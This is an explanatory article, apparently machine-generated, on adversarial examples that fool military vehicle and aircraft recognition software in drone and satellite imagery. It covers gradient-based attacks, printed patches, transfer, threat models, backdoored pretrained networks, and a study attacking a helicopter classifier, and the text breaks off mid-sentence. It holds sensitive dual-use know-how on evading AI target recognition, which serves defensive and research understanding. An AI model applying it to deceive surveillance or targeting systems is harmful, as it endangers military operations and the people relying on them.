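# Adversarial examples against the recognition of military vehicles and aircraft in surveillance imagery

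## Recognising weapon systems in images, and how recognition is fooled

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The models discussed here are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures. Armed forces use them for automatic target recognition, the military term for software that finds and identifies tanks, helicopters, aircraft and ships in images from drones, satellites and ground cameras. Unlike traditional camouflage, which is designed to fool the human eye, adversarial examples exploit the software's weaknesses, which differ from those of human vision. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a network label a tank as a truck.

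### From sensor to analyst

A sensor on a drone, aircraft or satellite records an image in visible light, in infrared or by radar. Hardware on board usually compresses the image and sends it over a data link. Software at the other end resizes it to the format that the neural network accepts, or cuts a large satellite scene into tiles. The network then returns labels, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system discards those below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps a "tank" label with a confidence of 0.55 but discards one with 0.45, so the analyst never sees it. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer real vehicles but raising more false alarms. The remaining labels appear on a screen, where the analyst accepts or rejects them.

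A physical attack changes the object or its surroundings before the sensor records the image, for example with paint or a printed sheet. A digital attack changes the image data after capture, so it requires access to the other side's data link or computers.

The best-known system of this kind is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to label drone video. Its first director, John Shanahan, wanted software to make a first pass over the footage so that analysts could spend their time confirming what it highlighted, according to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022). The present version, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and infrared with other intelligence. Its display shows yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike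 zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. NATO acquired a version in March 2025. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviews the journalist Katrina Manson about her history of the project. Manson says the system is used in every US combatant command and in the campaign against Iran, and Hendrix also points to AI systems in Ukraine and Gaza. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

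Officials praise the system mostly for its speed. Another official Harper quotes credits it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. The evidence on its accuracy is more limited and less favourable. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, special operators in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them, and more than half of the detections were still wrong after improvements. That software was early, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, still finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

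Palantir responds to concerns about error by saying that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). How much this protects against error depends on how people review the software's output. Operators increasingly click "accept" without knowing what the machine has surfaced or why, according to GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*. Even a diligent analyst who corrects wrong boxes in the software's output will not find a tank that the software failed to box, unless someone goes back to the raw image.

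Networks also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. They can fail on images that are out of distribution, meaning unlike their training images, such as desert footage for a network trained on green fields. GZERO Media also reports this failure in algorithms trained in one environment and used in another. An adversarial example differs in that somebody has searched for the failure, usually by computation.

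### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier assigns a whole image to one of several classes. Given a cropped photograph of a helicopter, it scores each type it was trained to recognise and selects the one with the highest score. It selects one of its classes even when the picture shows an empty field, unless it has a class for such images. A detector takes a whole scene, draws boxes around the objects in it and labels each one. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector's output for each object as a box (four numbers giving two corner points), a confidence and a category.

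YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, illustrates which parts of a detector an attacker can target. The version described in *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) lays grids of different fineness over the image and proposes three boxes in every cell. With the grid sizes given in *Daedalus* (2019), which are 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, this makes 10,647 candidate boxes per image, nearly all of which contain no object. Each box comes with four numbers for position and size, one score for each of 80 everyday classes, and an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object at all. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) explains that the detector is trained to give an objectness of 1 to the box that best fits a labelled object, and to give only "no object" for most of the others. In use, the software discards every box whose objectness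 falls below a preset threshold. Finally, non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident of several boxes on the same object and deletes the duplicates.

To hide a tank from a classifier, an attacker must make another class score highest. To hide it from YOLOv3, the attacker only has to push the objectness of the few boxes around the tank below the threshold, whatever their class scores. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) reports that the newer YOLOv8 predicts boxes and confidences directly. The default output described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) is a list of at most 300 detections with six numbers each, enough for a box, a confidence and a class but not for a separate objectness score. Against these newer models, the attacker has to push the class confidence below the threshold instead.

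### Why a tiny change can flip the answer

Suppose a very simple classifier labels grey images as "tank" or "truck". Each image has 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 in all, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the products. A positive total means "tank" and a negative one means "truck". In this example, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and one photograph of a tank scores +6. The usual formula for converting a score $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, gives 99.8 per cent for "tank".

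Suppose an attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. (This assumes that no pixel is already too near black or white.) In an ordinary 8-bit image that is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white, and hardly anyone would see it. Each changed pixel lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so ten thousand pixels lower it by 10, from +6 to −4. The probability of "tank" falls from 99.8 to 1.8 per cent.

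The change that the attacker adds to the pixel values is the perturbation, and the largest change allowed to any one pixel is epsilon, written $\epsilon$; here it is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the score can move by

$$\epsilon \, m \, n .$$

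With epsilon fixed, the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. In a 10 by 10 pixel image with weights of the same size, the attacker could move the score by only 0.1.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the contributions largely cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1 instead of 10. A perturbation's faintness is therefore a poor guide to its effect, which comes from thousands of changes that all push the score the same way. An attacker can calculate the smallest change per pixel needed to fool a linear classifier by dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights, which here gives 6/1,000, or 0.006. According to a formula in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), doubling that change moves the score from +6 to −6.

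Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent at an epsilon of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. That epsilon is large, but they justify it by arguing that the images are almost purely black and white, so people can still read the digits easily.

A deep network has no single list of weights from which to read off the direction, but calculus supplies a substitute. Training relies on a loss $J$, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the right one, and on its gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each of the network's parameters. The same calculation, carried one stage further back, shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each of those responses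 and moves every pixel by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The attack takes one backward pass through the network. It changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a classifier of everyday photographs, by changing each pixel's value by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Computing the gradient requires the parameters, so in this form the attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters.

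One big step assumes that the slope stays the same all the way, and in a deep network it does not. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and computed the gradient afresh after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\big\{x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big\}$$

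The step size $\alpha$ was 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. After every step, the Clip operation limits each pixel to within epsilon of its original value and keeps it on the scale. With an epsilon of 16, the attack ran for 20 steps. To force a specific wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label and moves against the gradient instead of along it. Wang and colleagues consider such targeted attacks harder than attacks where any wrong answer is enough.

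On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, the single-step method halved the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 at an epsilon of 2 out of 255. Larger values reduced accuracy little further until epsilon passed 32, when the noise began to make the images hard for humans to recognise too. At moderate epsilon, the iterated attack reduced accuracy more, with finer changes to the image. Kurakin and colleagues note that neither method guarantees that a given image will be misclassified.

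Goodfellow and colleagues thought modern deep networks fail for the same reason as the toy classifier, because they behave too much like linear models. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still called this explanation generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one, so if the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should share a region. The tests showed that they did not, and that the path from one to the other crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. One of the rival explanations in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) is that networks rely on features that do predict the label but that a slight change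 can overturn. The attack works on deep networks whichever explanation is right. But the toy sum shows only how small changes can add up, and is not a sound basis for predicting how much they will alter a particular military network's output.

### Patches, universal perturbations and transfer

A small perturbation spread over the whole image suits a digital attack, but a physical attacker can't slightly recolour the sky and the ground around a tank. Physical attacks therefore mostly use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one area that the attacker computes to mislead a model. The patch covers few pixels but may change them by any amount. In the toy example, changing 200 pixels (2 per cent of the image) by 0.5 each shifts the score by 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 10, as much as the invisible change to all 10,000 pixels.

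The pattern that the camera records always differs slightly from the one the attacker computed. Printers shift colours, and Wang and colleagues also list lighting, shadow, rotation and partial cover as causes of loss. A patch computed as a flat square fits badly on a curved surface and works only from certain angles. The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to compute the pattern against many randomly rotated, darkened, shrunk or blurred variants of the picture at once and keep what works on average.

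Faint perturbations can survive a camera too. Kurakin and colleagues printed their images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, without special care, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that, in that work, crude single-step perturbations survived being photographed better than finely tuned iterative ones. But fooling a classifier with a sheet of paper photographed head-on under office lights is much easier than fooling one with a vehicle seen from a drone.

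A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that works on many images. *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024), for example, applies one to several views of an object. The attacker looks for a change, within epsilon, that raises the average loss over a set of images, and can then add it to new images without further computation. In the toy classifier, the best change depends only on the weights, so the same pattern makes the classifier label every image with a "tank" score below 10 as a "truck". A deep network's gradient, however, differs from image to image, so a universal perturbation usually needs a larger epsilon than one computed for a single image.

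An attack transfers if it is computed on one model and also fools a different one. Transfer matters most in black-box attacks, where the attacker can at most see the model's outputs for chosen inputs, because the attacker can train a substitute model and compute the gradient on that. In the toy example, transfer depends on how often the two models' weights agree in sign. Suppose a second classifier also gives the tank a score of +6 and has weights of the same size, with the same sign as the first classifier's at 90 per cent of the pixels. The perturbation lowers the score by 9 at those pixels and raises it by 1 at the rest, so the score falls to −2 and the attack succeeds. If the signs agree at only 60 per cent of the pixels, the score falls by 2, to +4, and the image is still classified as a tank.

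Adversarial examples also transfer only partially between real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one of them partly on adversarial examples. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the adversarial examples computed on it, but only 40.9 per cent of those computed on the other network. Transfer lost more than half of the effect, even though the two networks had the same task and the same training digits.

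### Three errors and two measures

An attack on a detector can cause three kinds of error. The detector can miss a target, leaving a tank in the image without a box. It can box a target but mislabel it, for example labelling a tank as a lorry or an enemy helicopter as a friendly one. It can also draw a box where there is no target, such as on a bare field, a decoy or a civilian car. An analyst with time to look has a chance to catch a wrong label or a false target, but large numbers of false boxes take up that time. *Daedalus* attacks non-maximum suppression, the step meant to remove surplus boxes. An attack on a classifier that has no class for "nothing here" can only cause mislabelling.

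The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker wants. The result depends on which images are counted. Suppose a classifier correctly names 80 of 100 tank images before an attack, and only 30 of those 80 after it. Counting every error gives a rate of 70 per cent, although 20 of the errors were there before the attack. Counting only the images that the model had right before the attack gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent. For a detector, the rate also depends on the confidence threshold. If an attack lowers the confidence score for a tank from 0.9 to 0.4, the detector misses the tank at a threshold of 0.5 but still detects it at 0.3.

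The other measure, mean average precision or mAP, rates a detector's accuracy from 0 to 1 over all classes and thresholds. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box sufficiently. The yardstick for overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together, and the traditional minimum is 0.5. For each class, the evaluator ranks all boxes by confidence, goes down the list and notes at each correct box what share of the boxes so far were right. The average of these shares over all real objects, with zero for every object that the detector never found, is the average precision of the class, and mAP is the mean over classes. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the figures.)

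For example, a detector might draw three boxes on an image of two tanks: a correct one with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.7. The share of boxes that are correct is 1 down to the first correct box and 2/3 down to the second, so the average precision is 0.83. If an attack removes the last box, the average precision falls to 0.5. If it instead moves the false box to the top of the ranking, the shares become 1/2 and 2/3 and the average precision falls to 0.58. Missed, false and misnamed targets can all lower mAP, so you can't tell from a fall in mAP alone which of these errors the attack caused.

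mAP also depends on how much overlap is required. On COCO, a public benchmark of everyday scenes, YOLOv3 scores 0.579 when an overlap of 0.5 is enough, but only 0.330 on the benchmark's average over stricter requirements. Redmon and Farhadi complain that mAP depends only on the ranking within each class, so a detector can produce many low-confidence false boxes and still get a perfect score. An analyst works at one fixed threshold and has to deal with every box above it, so a drop in mAP from, say, 0.8 to 0.6 does not translate into a number of missed tanks.

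## What an attacker must know, reach and change

In the toy example of the tank classifier, the attacker knew every weight and could change every pixel. An army tries to prevent both. A threat model sets out what an attack assumes about the attacker: the goal, the knowledge of the model, the access to the image or to the object in it, and the constraints on the change. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), which tests printed patches seen from the air, treats access and constraints together as the attacker's "capability". They are better kept separate, because easy access can come with severe constraints. For example, a tank crew has complete access to its own tank but can't control the weather. Weather doesn't matter to a hacker who has broken into a video feed, but the hacker has to go unnoticed.

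Under the official US taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published by the standards institute NIST (2025), hiding a tank from recognition software is an integrity violation, because the software then gives answers that suit the attacker. An availability attack keeps users from getting answers in time, and a privacy attack extracts secrets such as the model's parameters. Here, stealing the parameters matters mostly because it helps the attacker prepare to hide the tank.

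A more ambitious attack can be easier to discover. *SAIPAS* (2025), an attack on target recognition in radar images, succeeds if the target gets any wrong label. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) tries to make a vehicle detector find nothing at all. The three researchers, from the Dutch research institute TNO, warn that this result could itself raise suspicion. If the detector normally boxes people and civilian cars too, an image of a busy road with no boxes looks wrong. They suggest attacks on specific object types as a next step.

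An attacker may have other goals. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones. *FlyTrap* (2025) uses a patterned umbrella to make a camera drone that is tracking a person come dangerously close, so that the attacker can capture or crash it. An army that runs similar software may also want its own models to keep recognising the altered image.

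### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack on a classified model requires a copy of it. (NIST counts the training data as white-box knowledge too, but the gradient doesn't require them.) Van Lier and colleagues name several routes to one:

- An insider in a joint project with a partner country or company passes the model on.
- An eavesdropper intercepts it during federated learning, in which several partners train one model at separate sites and exchange updates over a network.
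- Hackers steal it.
- Engineers extract it from captured hardware.
- The army has built its system on an open-source model that anyone can download.

*FlyTrap* justifies its white-box assumption by pointing out that an attacker can buy the same consumer drone and reverse-engineer it. An attacker can't buy a classified targeting system and would have to capture one. Capture is more plausible for a detector that runs on board a drone, which may come down in enemy territory, than for one that runs only at a ground station. A captured copy also becomes less useful once the defender retrains or replaces the model.

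Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful white-box attack generally unlikely, because layers of encryption, access controls and physical security protect military systems. They add that its potentially severe consequences make such an attack attractive to an adversary. These are judgements, without figures for the probability or the damage. White-box experiments are useful even if no enemy gets the model file, because they show how badly a model can fail in the worst case. NIST gives this as the main reason for running them, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer* describes its own white-box setting as an upper bound.

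Partial knowledge, often called grey-box, covers everything between having a full copy of the model and having none. The attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or have images much like the training images. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to protect aerial car detectors, considers one such setting the most practical for an attacker, who downloads an open pre-trained model, collects images and trains a stand-in for the defender's detector. For simplicity, the study assumes that the attacker's images are the same as the defender's. Against a classified system, the attacker would have to guess what the defender's images were like. An army can photograph its own tanks from every side, probably more thoroughly than its enemy can, but it is much less likely to know which camera, altitude and waveband the enemy's training images came from. In the TNO experiment, a pattern computed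 for one type of camera lost most of its effect on a camera that used another waveband.

Armies that reuse public models make it easier for attackers to gain partial knowledge of their systems. Military training images are scarce, so developers often take a network that somebody else has trained on everyday pictures and adapt its last layers. Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues, in *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, a paper from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, warn that whoever uploaded the network may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a chosen visual trigger. They cite an experiment in which researchers planted one in a network for American traffic signs. A system for Swedish signs built on that network inherited the weakness, and a sticker on a sign greatly reduced its accuracy. An attacker using this method doesn't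 need to break into the army's systems, but can't ensure that the army will download the compromised network.

In the research literature, black-box attackers, who cannot see the model's parameters, often succeed using only its outputs. NIST distinguishes attacks that use the model's confidence scores from attacks that use only its final labels. With scores, the attacker estimates the gradient by changing the image slightly and checking whether the confidence in "tank" rises or falls. With labels alone, the attacker starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original photograph while keeping the label wrong. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces open for normal use, such as those of cloud services.

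An attacker can't submit images to a classified targeting model, such as one in the Maven Smart System, and read off its confidence, which rules out most of these methods. Svenmarck and colleagues warn that an attacker can deceive a network without knowing its internals, but both of their black-box examples depend on the network's outputs. In one, the attacker trains a substitute on the network's responses to a sparse sample of inputs. In the other, a genetic algorithm tries variants of an input until one fools the network.

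An army gets some feedback from the battlefield because it can see which of its vehicles the enemy strikes. In *Zebra Trucks*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL on Russian trucks painted with bold stripes in 2026, a spokesman for the Ukrainian defence initiative Brave1 said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage. But this is a very slow way to query a recognition model. If an army could observe five drone passes a day, it would need 200 days to collect 1,000 results. Weather, chance and the decisions of human operators would make each result harder to interpret, and the model might change in the meantime.

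An attacker who can't query the target must rely on transfer from substitute models trained without any queries. Alhajjar writes that attackers can approximate a white-box attack through transfer, but the approximation may be as poor as in the handwriting experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacker also can't measure how much effectiveness is lost in transfer, and learns whether the pattern works only by using it.

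### What the attacker can reach

An attacker who knows the model must also get the altered image to it. Chen, in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022), follows a military operation through the six steps of the "kill chain", from finding a target to assessing the strike. Chen finds that, without a cyberattack, an adversarial example can enter the first step only where a sensor collects data on the target. To use this entry point, the attacker has to put the adversarial pattern on the target itself.

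Van Lier and colleagues point out that a digital attack requires two separate intrusions, which need not happen in the same place. The attacker needs the full model to compute the perturbation, but only needs access to the model's input, such as the camera hardware or its output stream, to apply it. The entry points they list include over-the-air software updates, weaknesses in the supply chain, and physical access during maintenance. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) also assumes unauthorised access to the video before it reaches the detector, on the grounds that computers installed next to cameras at fixed sites are now common and exposed. That argument applies better to a camera on a perimeter fence than to a drone on an encrypted link.

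Once inside the system, a digital attacker can perturb every pixel of the image, however far away the tank is, and keep the perturbation too faint for a person to see. Van Lier and colleagues consider this faintness essential because the operator must remain unaware of the attack. The perturbation is added after the camera captures the image, so haze, shadow and viewing angle do not affect it.

A physical attacker does not need to breach any system. In Alhajjar's view this favours the defender of contested ground, because armies prefer to send drones and robots where the risk to soldiers is highest, and there the other side has the time and the control over its surroundings to prepare. But the pattern must still work despite everything between the object and the network. NIST notes that detectors are harder to fool physically than classifiers, because the pattern has to defeat several candidate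 boxes of different sizes at once, from varying distances and angles. The attacker may also not know where the sensor will be. Unlike earlier radar attacks, *SAIPAS* does not assume that the attacker knows the viewing angle in advance. But it still assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the radar's technical specifications, and enough time to place metal reflectors on the target and the ground around it.

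Attackers can also interfere while the defender is training the model. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of detecting poisoned training data in military object detection, casts doubt on attacks that require access to the data or the imaging equipment, because armed forces protect both strictly. It adds that testers would notice a detector that fails on an entire class. A backdoor that reacts only to a particular patch might pass those tests, so the study concentrates on that case. To use such a backdoor, the attacker must poison the training data and also get the patch onto the vehicle.

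### A tank under drone surveillance

Suppose that a drone films a tank at the edge of a field, and a detector at the ground station puts boxes on an analyst's screen. The attacker wants no box on the tank. For the two kinds of attack, the following must be true:

| | Altering the video feed | Altering the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The attacker has the detector, or a substitute similar enough for transfer | The same |
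| Access | The attacker can write to this drone's feed during the flight | The crew can fit the pattern before the drone arrives |
| Survival | The perturbation withstands whatever compression and resizing still lie ahead of it | The pattern withstands distance, angle, light, dirt and weather, and then compression and resizing |
| Human observers | The analyst relies on the boxes and overlooks a tank that is in plain view | The analyst overlooks a tank with a conspicuous pattern on it |
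| Other sensors | No other drone, satellite or radar gives the tank away, or the attacker has breached those too | The pattern also works against every other sensor that sees the tank |

All five conditions have to hold at once. If each had, to take an invented figure, an independent probability of 0.8, the attack would succeed with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. An experiment that starts with the model in hand and the pattern in place sets the first two probabilities to 1, which raises the result to 51 per cent. Most experiments also leave out human observers and other sensors. Their success rates are therefore some evidence about the "survival" row but little about the others.

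Distance shows how much harder survival is for the physical attacker. The width of an object in an image, in pixels, is

$$w = \frac{f \, W}{d},$$

where $W$ is its real width, $d$ its distance and $f$ the focal length of the camera expressed in pixels. Van Lier and colleagues use a version of this formula to work out the boxes around their vehicles. If a tank is 140 pixels wide at 1 kilometre, it is only 28 pixels wide at 5 kilometres with the same lens. Any pattern on it then covers 25 times fewer pixels, and its fine details merge. The tank itself also gives the detector less to work with, so a distant tank can be easier to miss even without a pattern. A full-frame perturbation added to the feed keeps all its pixels at any distance.

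Video makes both attacks harder because the detector has many images in which to find the tank. A ten-second pass at 30 frames a second gives 300 images. If the attack hides the tank in 95 per cent of them, the detector still finds it in 15. The analyst would see those detections if the software shows every one, but might not if it requires several in a row. A study that reports only success per image therefore doesn't establish whether the analyst would see the tank.

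The two attacks also differ in scale. One doctored software update could add a perturbation to the feeds of a whole fleet of drones and hide every tank they film. A pattern on a tank protects only that tank, but it might work against any drone that passes, including ones the attacker knows nothing about.

### Would an attacker inside the feed bother?

An attacker who can alter the enemy's video seems to have more direct options than adding a faint perturbation, such as cutting the feed, replacing it with old footage or erasing a tank from the picture. More generally, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that when an attacker has access to a system, ordinary cyberattacks on its AI components are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model.

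Cutting the feed is the easiest option, but the operator will notice at once and can send another drone. Replacing the feed avoids a blank screen, but the substitute has to match what the drone is doing, and old footage will not change when the operator turns the camera. Old footage works better against a fixed camera pointed at an empty road.

Erasing the tank from the video is a more serious alternative to adversarial perturbation. *Fast Object Removal Attacks* describes software that runs its own detector on the stolen stream, finds the target in each frame and edits only that region. The attacker doesn't need to know beforehand where the target will appear, and can use any detector fast enough for live video. If the removal is convincing, the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's model either, because the picture no longer contains a tank. A convincing removal also deceives a human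 analyst, who would still see the tank under a faint perturbation.

A perturbation still has some advantages over erasing the tank from the video. An attacker who has compromised the camera can add the same universal perturbation to every frame without finding the tank first. To erase the tank, the attacker has to find it and invent a plausible background that stays consistent as the drone moves. If a second drone films the same field, anyone who compares the two videos can tell that the first was altered. With a perturbation, both videos show the tank, and the missing detection box looks like one of the detector's ordinary mistakes. An attacker who wants to mislead the software for months without revealing the breach might well prefer a perturbation.

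An intruder who has reached the detection software can even more simply raise its confidence threshold or delete boxes from its output, neither of which needs a gradient. A perturbation makes sense mainly for an attacker who can reach the images but not the software, and who values secrecy over certainty. The objection is therefore right for most intruders, and it strengthens the case for ordinary network security. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks. The objection does not apply to a pattern on the tank, which reaches the network through the drone's own camera.

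### How military and policy authors see the danger

Early military writing treated adversarial examples as a problem of trust in unfamiliar software. *Why the Failure?*, a 2018 paper by Tomsett and colleagues that Chen cites, discussed the opacity of machine-learning models, their weakness to adversarial examples, and what both would mean for armies that fight in coalition. The US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence supported the work. Svenmarck and colleagues, writing for a NATO meeting also in 2018, found no complete remedy and advised armed forces to minimise outside access to their models and defence techniques until one exists.

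Other authors stress how little equipment an attacker needs. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, writes that physical objects can now be used for cyberattacks and gives the example of a few pieces of tape on a stop sign. It lists the military among the five areas most immediately affected. Alhajjar, writing for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, argues that armies can't count on such attacks being rare, since their opponents will have the time and ability to prepare them. He wants humans to remain in or on the loop because they can recognise an attack and correct the system. This safeguard works better against visible changes, such as a strange pattern on a truck, than against perturbations that people can't see.

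Chen makes the boldest claim, that adversarial examples could interrupt the entire kill chain, and supports it with a computer wargame. A blue side sends a reconnaissance drone and F-35 fighters against an airfield defended by a red side. In the first run, the drone detects and locates the target within two seconds, and the fighters destroy it about six minutes into the mission. In the second run, the target carries adversarial patterns, and the drone takes 358 seconds to detect it and 705 seconds to locate it. The drone must come within about 3 nautical miles to recognise the target, and red air defences shoot it down. Blue loses four aircraft and gives up after about 31 minutes.

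However, the wargame contained no neural network or adversarial example. Chen represented the patterns by lowering a coefficient for how well the drone recognises the target, from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The result shows what can happen to a mission if recognition fails badly, but gives no evidence that a pattern on an airfield would make it fail. Chen also reports only one set of figures for each case, so readers cannot tell how much chance affected the 31 minutes.

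Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, give the most sceptical assessment in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They examined attacks meant to hide objects and concluded that many are infeasible in practice, because the attacker would need too much knowledge and would have to reach the system in impractical ways. They consider older methods of hiding objects more practical and more effective. RAND also recommends combining data from different types of sensor, at different resolutions and sampling rates, which would force an attacker to fool them all.

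NIST's 2025 taxonomy takes no position on how likely such attacks are in war, but it includes some evidence on what attackers do in civilian life. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing perturbations. People who tried to fool the face recognition of the identity service ID.me used masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. An army has far more resources than a fraudster, so it might invest in computed patterns. But it usually can't test them against a classified model, whereas a fraudster can try again within minutes and see whether the trick worked.

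## The helicopter classifier attacked in South Korea

Researchers who can't test an attack on a classified military model can train their own model and attack that instead. South Korean researchers have done this with a helicopter classifier. Their country's army is interested in recognition software because it is shrinking and wants automated surveillance to take over some of its soldiers' work.

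Kim, Kim and Moon (2020), in *The Study on The Identification Model of Friend or Foe on Helicopter*, trained a convolutional neural network, the usual type for images, to distinguish the AH-64 Apache from the Mi-17. The AH-64, which South Korea flies, stood for "friend", and the Mi-17, common in communist countries, stood for "foe". The network classified 97.8 per cent of the test images correctly. Its precision, the share of images given a label that were labelled correctly, was 97.3 per cent, and its recall, the share of a type's images that it identified correctly, was 98.5 per cent.

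The network learned to distinguish two types of helicopter, not friend from foe. The AH-64 is an attack helicopter and the Mi-17 is mainly a transport. Kim and colleagues found that the features the network's layers responded to most strongly included the wheels and air intakes on both types, the weapons on the AH-64, and the windows on the Mi-17. The network might therefore classify a friendly transport helicopter with wheels and a row of windows as an enemy.

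Three months later the same team published a classifier with more suitable labels. *The Study on CNN based Helicopter Type Classification Model* (Kim, Moon and Kim, 2020) describes a network that separates attack helicopters from "mobile" ones, the South Korean army's term for those that carry troops and supplies. The network was 98.9 per cent accurate and again relied mostly on rotor shafts, wheels and air intakes.

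### The attack and its success rates

In *Evasion Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Helicopter Recognition Systems*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier with nearly the same two classes, attack and transport helicopters. They report an average attack success rate of 81.9 per cent, and 90.1 per cent at an epsilon of 0.4. The rate rose rapidly up to that epsilon and slowly after it.

Lee and colleagues may have attacked one of the 2020 classifiers, but the evidence is weak. A Taewan Kim is an author of all three papers, and the classes match those in the second paper. However, Lee and colleagues write that they gathered images of attack and transport helicopters for their experiments, which suggests a new dataset and probably a newly trained network.

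Their abstract omits the number of images, the network's design, its accuracy before the attack and how much the attacker knew about the network. The missing accuracy matters least. Suppose the network classified 980 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and misclassified 901 afterwards, including the 20 it had already got wrong. Excluding those 20 would lower the success rate only from 90.1 to 89.9 per cent.

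The attacker's knowledge matters much more, because a white-box result is an upper bound on what an enemy who has never seen the model could achieve. An iterated white-box attack on an undefended network usually succeeds on almost every image, even at an epsilon far smaller than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reported epsilon of 0.4 was on that scale, the survival of a tenth of the images would fit a single-step attack better, or one computed on a different model.

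The success rate was probably well below the average at small epsilons, which produce the only perturbations with a chance of going unnoticed. If the average covers all the epsilons tested, the values below 0.4 must have lowered it, since the rate kept rising as epsilon increased beyond 0.4. If, for example, the researchers tested ten values from 0.1 to 1.0, the seven from 0.4 upwards would each have reached at least 90.1 per cent, so the other three could have averaged no more than 63 per cent.

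Chance provides another baseline for the success rate. If both classes are equally common, a classifier that can't make out anything in the picture is still wrong about half the time, so heavy random noise could produce a "success rate" near 50 per cent without calculating any gradients. A rate of 90.1 per cent is well above that, which is good evidence that the perturbation pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer and did not merely spoil the picture. A rate of 55 per cent at a small epsilon would be much harder to interpret without a random-noise control.

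### How visible a change of 0.4 is

Lee and colleagues write that their adversarial examples appear "unproblematic to the human eye". Whether that is plausible depends on the scale of epsilon, which their abstract also omits. There are three likely candidates:

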